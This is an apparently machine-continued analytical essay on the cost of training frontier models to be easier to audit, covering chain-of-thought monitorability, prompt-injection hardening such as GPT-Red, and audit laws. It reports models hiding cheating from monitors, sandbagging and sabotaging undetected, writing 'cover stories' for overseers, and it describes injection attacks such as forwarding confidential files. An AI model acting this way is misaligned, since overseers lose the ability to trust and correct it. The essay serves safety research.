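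A developer can repair some of the damage afterwards. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for making the model's own answer easier to predict than the reasoning from other attempts at the same question does, so generic reasoning that would fit any answer gets no reward. For example, if an answer has a probability of 0.8 given the reasoning that led to it, and 0.2 given the reasoning from each of three other attempts, the average across all four is 0.35. Before adjusting for the answer's length, the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83.

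They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. On difficult science questions, its monitorability score, assigned by an AI judge, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of that loss and gave up about 20% of the saving in length. For example, if the first training had cut a response from 1,000 tokens to 600, the repair would lengthen it to about 680. On competition mathematics, the repair recovered only 24% of the loss and gave up more than a quarter of the saving. Accuracy on the mathematics and a general knowledge test stayed the same or improved.

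The repair also helped with deliberate concealment. A seven-billion-parameter model had learned to hide its cheating on programming tests, and a monitor caught only 1.4% of cases. After the repair, the monitor caught 37.4%, still a minority, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

Making a model easier to audit doesn't always require a tradeoff. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning more informative without extra effort, though training with longer contexts may weaken this effect even as it improves performance.

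For frontier models, however, the tradeoff between visible reasoning and capability seems to be getting worse. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predict text better before fine-tuning can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Keeping all the reasoning visible could therefore mean giving up some of the improvements that make models more capable. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers already see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute found in its own tests that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

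### Which results can be compared?

The compute multipliers are roughly comparable, but the measures of interpretability mostly aren't. Elimadi's adversarially trained GPT-2 Small needed an eighth as many connections as the ordinary copy at 95% faithfulness, while Gao and colleagues report circuits 16 times smaller. The two figures can't be compared directly to conclude that weight sparsity is twice as good, because a connection in Elimadi's graph joins whole components and carries up to 768 numbers, whereas for Gao and colleagues it is a single weight.

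The two teams also tested their circuits differently. Elimadi replaced the values of connections outside the circuit with values from a sentence in which the names were swapped. Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation, because they had found that using values from an altered input made it too easy to get a good score. For example, if both versions of a test use the same variable name, that method can't detect that the circuit is missing the part that copies the name.

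Scores for saliency maps and written reasoning also measure different things. Until someone runs the planted-behaviour test described earlier on models prepared by each method, the table can show what the methods cost but not how much each one improves auditing for the money.

| Method | Price | Largest model tested | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on a finished model | About $40,000 per layer for a model like Grok 4 (rough calculation); incomplete reconstruction | Claude 3 Sonnet | Feature scores; for a 70-billion-parameter model, searches for planted behaviours |
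| Gradient penalty | About 2 times the compute per step | Small image classifiers | Saliency maps and a small human study |
| Adversarial training for sparse maps | About 1.7 times the compute per step; from a small gain to a ten-point loss of accuracy | Image classifiers | Sparsity and pixel-removal scores |
| Weight-sparse transformers | 100–1,000 times the compute to train and to run | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for simple coding tasks, three of them checked by hand |
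| ParityTransformer | About 8–14 times the training cost | 1.3 billion parameters | Feature edits and SAE benchmarks |
| Readable reasoning | Forgone training gains; about a fifth of the saving in length in one test | 120 billion parameters | An AI judge's scores; for a smaller model, detection of cheating |
| Ten-step adversarial training | About 8.7 times the compute per step; weaker performance on some tasks | 124 million parameters | Features and circuits for two tasks |

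## Would developers pay for this mainly to ease auditing?

On current evidence, developers probably wouldn't pay for this mainly to ease auditing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already train their models adversarially, but they do it for security and use very different attacks from the one that simplified GPT-2 Small. To help auditors, they would probably have to add a new kind of training and justify most of its cost by its value for auditing. A short extra stage would take little money or time. The bigger obstacles are that it might make the model worse and that nobody has shown it would help an auditor with a model as large as theirs.

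### What developers do now

Developers mostly use adversarial training against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An agent summarising an inbox might read an email with an instruction to forward confidential files, and the developer wants it to ignore the instruction and finish the summary.

OpenAI has published the most detail. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe training a language model to write such attacks. Each round goes roughly like this:

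1. The program picks a task, a model to attack, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal, such as getting the model to post a password to a website.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the model, reads the result and revises the attack.
3. The program inserts the final version and lets the model carry on with its task.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the other model earns one if it resists and completes the task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

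OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of its production model GPT-5.6. One kind of attack inserts text that imitates the model's own chain of thought. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, so OpenAI is clearly willing to spend a lot of compute on robustness. OpenAI reports in its announcement of *GPT-Red* (2026) that normal capabilities were unaffected.

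OpenAI has since extended the method to its next model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on realistic scenarios containing automated attacks, a process it calls "model hardening" in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025). Anthropic shows Claude prompt injections in simulated web content during reinforcement learning and rewards it for refusing to comply. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) also lists measures against injected instructions, under the heading of potential abuse.

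The stated reason in each case is security or preventing misuse. No major developer appears to have used adversarial training, or publicly proposed using it, to make a production model easier to interpret. The nearest precedent is the brief trial by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, which involved only toy models.

The security training might happen to make models easier to audit, but there is little reason to expect it. GPT-Red writes persuasive text, and the model learns which instructions to trust, whereas Elimadi's attack slightly shifts the vectors of ordinary text, and the model learns to predict the same next token anyway. Learning which instructions to trust could leave most of the model's features as tangled as before. OpenAI could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with GPT-Red's attacks and one without, and comparing their features and circuits.

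### How much would auditing have to justify?

A developer who wants robustness anyway should count only the extra cost of making the training useful to auditors. Let C_s be the cost of the security training it would do in any case, and C the cost of a programme that also helps auditors, with lost performance included in both. The second programme is worth choosing if

$$V + \Delta S > C - C_s$$

where V is the value of the help to auditors and ΔS is the value of any added security. If the developer has no use for robustness, C_s and ΔS are zero, and V has to cover the whole cost.

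A further training stage on 1% of Grok 4's token count would cost an estimated $42 million with a ten-step attack and $16 million with a two-step one. If a developer already planned the two-step version for security, and only the ten-step version helped auditors, easier auditing would have to be worth the extra $26 million. But developers seem to be planning neither version. If they added the ten-step stage to their current prompt-injection training, easier auditing would have to be worth nearly all of the $42 million.

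The new stage might replace some existing security training, since robustness to embedding-space attacks can carry over to attacks with real tokens. It probably wouldn't replace much of the prompt-injection training. In one test, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got an agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut its prices. A model that tolerates small shifts in its token vectors could still act on a message like that.

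The largest developers could afford the compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends $42 million in about nine hours. A similar stage for a model trained a year after Grok 4 might cost $150 million if costs grew at the usual rate, which is less than two days of spending. Adversarial training throughout Grok 4's pre-training would have cost about five weeks of that spending.

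### Turning compute into delay

A developer may worry less about the money than about falling behind. Suppose the compute used for frontier models grows by a factor of g each year, and adversarial training multiplies the compute for a whole training run by m. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can then do only 1/m as much ordinary training. The frontier was at that level t years ago, where gᵗ = m, so the delay in years is

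$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of about 5 each year. The further stage, on 1% of the token count, adds 8.7% to the compute. The delay is therefore ln(1.087)/ln(5), or 0.052 years, which is about 19 days.

The table also shows the delay for other growth rates. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 for g. Growth may slow, because part of it has come from longer training runs. Their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would no longer be worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, g would fall to about 3.6.

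| Adversarial training | m | Delay, g = 3.6 | Delay, g = 4 | Delay, g = 5 | Delay, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further stage, 1% of the token count | 1.087 | 24 days | 22 days | 19 days | 17 days |
| Further stage, 5.4% of the token count | 1.47 | 3.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.9 months | 2.6 months |
| Throughout pre-training | 8.7 | 20 months | 19 months | 16 months | 14 months |

These delays measure how far the developer falls behind in scale. If it instead kept ordinary training at full length, a 100-day run on the same chips would finish about nine days late.

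We can express the delays as lost capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 19 days of progress amounts to about 0.7 points and 16 months to about 19 points. These figures probably overstate the harm, because some progress comes from better methods, which a developer with less compute can still use. But they leave out any direct damage adversarial training does to the model's performance.

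### When an audit decides whether to release a model

The argument for paying is strongest if a developer has a valuable model that it doesn't dare release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Researchers also described models that hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy whoever is monitoring them.

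Suppose releasing such a model would be worth $4.2 billion, and the developer will release it only if an audit gives enough assurance. An adversarial training stage that cost $42 million in compute would break even if it raised the chance of a justified release by one percentage point. But if the stage also hurt performance enough to make the model 1% less valuable, the developer could lose up to another $42 million, and the chance would have to rise by about two points.

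Auditors also have good reason to look beyond a model's behaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. These were adversarial tests, and in OpenAI's other evaluations Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, OpenAI concluded that the results "underscore the importance of developing alignment auditing techniques" that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

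That conclusion supports research on model internals in general, and adversarial training is only one option. OpenAI already uses classifiers that read the activations of an ordinary model, GPT-5.6, to detect cyber abuse. But detecting a known kind of abuse is easier than discovering an unknown objective, so an auditor might still need a model that is easier to interpret to discover one.

Some developers are considering keeping their strongest models for internal use. That would weaken the security argument for adversarial training because fewer outsiders could attack the model. An internal agent might still read a malicious web page, though. The model would also still need an audit. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." With a weaker security argument, developers would have to justify a larger share of the cost by the benefit to auditing.

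### Do audit laws require legible models?

Starting in 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require the large developers it covers to pay for annual independent audits. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first US state law to require such audits. A company that newly becomes large enough to be covered has 90 days before the requirement applies.

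But "audit" has a different meaning in the Illinois law. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The law requires each developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so much of the audit concerns whether the developer has followed its own framework.

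The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must also provide all materials "reasonably necessary" to complete the audit. An auditor might argue that this includes access to a model's internals, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the law explicitly requires that access or requires a developer to make the internals legible.

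California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act appear to require even less. Under both laws, developers must publish safety frameworks, but Akerman, another law firm, pointed out that neither state yet had a clear way to verify that developers follow them.

The Illinois law could still indirectly encourage developers to build legible models. If a developer promised in its framework to examine a model's internals before release, the auditor would have to check that it had done so. A more legible model would make the promise easier to keep. But developers write their own frameworks, and a developer that expects an auditor to check every promise may make fewer of them.

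### Competition, classifiers and missing evidence

Competition gives developers a reason not to pay. Customers can compare models' performance and prices but can't easily see which is easier to audit. Fortune (2026) reported a departing Anthropic researcher's view that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. That fear has some basis. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

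Yet developers do accept some delays. OpenAI paused a large reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August 2026, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have it use tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Developers might therefore accept a 19-day delay, but these measures protect against more immediate dangers. OpenAI, for example, introduced strict controls on training and testing after its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

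Separate safeguards also weaken the case for adversarial training by making further robustness less valuable. In Anthropic's tests of its browser agent, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards, which include classifiers that scan incoming content for hidden instructions. No browser attacks succeeded in tests of a later model, Opus 5, but according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, this result depends on two layers of defence outside the model.

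An external classifier can be added or replaced without retraining the model or invalidating an audit of its internals. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as separate products, but both use the same model, with classifiers added to Fable, as *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains. An audit of that model's features and circuits would therefore apply to both.

But classifiers like these are designed to detect known kinds of attack or abuse. They don't show an auditor whether the model has a hidden objective, so they are an alternative to adversarial training mainly for security. Even there, OpenAI and Anthropic use classifiers alongside adversarial training, not as a full replacement for it.

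The lack of evidence at scale is harder to answer. A developer could pay for the training, lose some performance and find that auditors do no better. But it could try the method on a smaller model before risking its best one. For a model that took 1% of Grok 4's compute, the further stage would cost about $420,000, and an ordinarily trained copy for comparison would add about $50,000. The developer could then run the planted-behaviour test on both models. This experiment would be sensible even for a developer who doubts that the method works.

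### Auditing a copy

A developer could avoid the loss of performance by releasing the ordinary model and giving auditors an adversarially trained copy, but the copy might lack a hidden behaviour that the released model has. The copy could still be useful if it made hidden behaviours much easier to find. Suppose an auditor would find a certain behaviour 40% of the time in the released model and 80% of the time in a copy that still has it. If the behaviour survives adversarial training 60% of the time, an auditor who examines only the copy will find it 48% of the time, a small improvement. If it survives less than half of the time, the auditor would do better to examine the released model.

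These numbers are invented, but they show how little a clean result might mean. If the auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the released model has the behaviour, finding nothing in the copy lowers that to about 5.5%. Finding nothing in the released model lowers it to about 6.3%. (This assumes that the auditor never raises a false alarm.)

A positive finding is more useful because the auditor can check it. If a feature in the copy seems to trigger a harmful behaviour, the auditor can collect the inputs that activate it and try them on the released model. If the behaviour appears there too, the auditor has confirmed the problem in the released model itself. So a developer could reasonably use a robust copy to look for problems, but not to certify that there are none.

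Releasing the robust version would avoid this problem, but developers would have to decide when to do the adversarial training. Frontier models go through extensive reinforcement learning after pre-training, unlike Elimadi's GPT-2 Small. If adversarial training comes before reinforcement learning, the later training might entangle the features again. If it comes afterwards, it might damage the skills and safe behavior the model has just learned. Developers would need to test both orders, which adds to the cost of finding a method that works.

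### Could rules or subsidies change the answer?

A rule requiring all leading developers to run the same 19-day stage could remove much of the competitive disadvantage, although each would still have to pay for the compute and accept any loss of performance. Some in the industry want coordination of this general kind. In a paper quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that without a global mechanism, companies and governments will make difficult safety decisions under competitive pressure. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development.

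However, requiring adversarial training in such a rule would be premature. Developers could comply by using a weak attack or a form of training that doesn't help auditors. A better rule might require auditors to find planted behaviours at a certain rate and let each developer choose how to make that possible. Some developers might do so by building better tools for ordinary models. Regulators would have to make the planted behaviours realistic, since otherwise auditors could pass the test and still miss problems that arise naturally.

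Legal liability would give developers a more direct reason to pay. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, argues in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that third-party audits need to be combined with liability. If a developer had to pay for the harm caused by a hidden objective, finding that objective before release would be worth more to it. This incentive would be weaker if courts couldn't trace the harm to the model.

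Subsidies could cover the compute, but the largest developers can afford a short adversarial stage, and a grant wouldn't restore lost performance. Public money would probably be better spent on the planted-behaviour experiment. A single developer has limited incentive to fund it, because competitors could use the published results for free. Regulators may not learn much from the Illinois audits, because no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports, according to DLA Piper (2026). A funder could require researchers to publish their methods, their failures and how often auditors found the planted behaviours.
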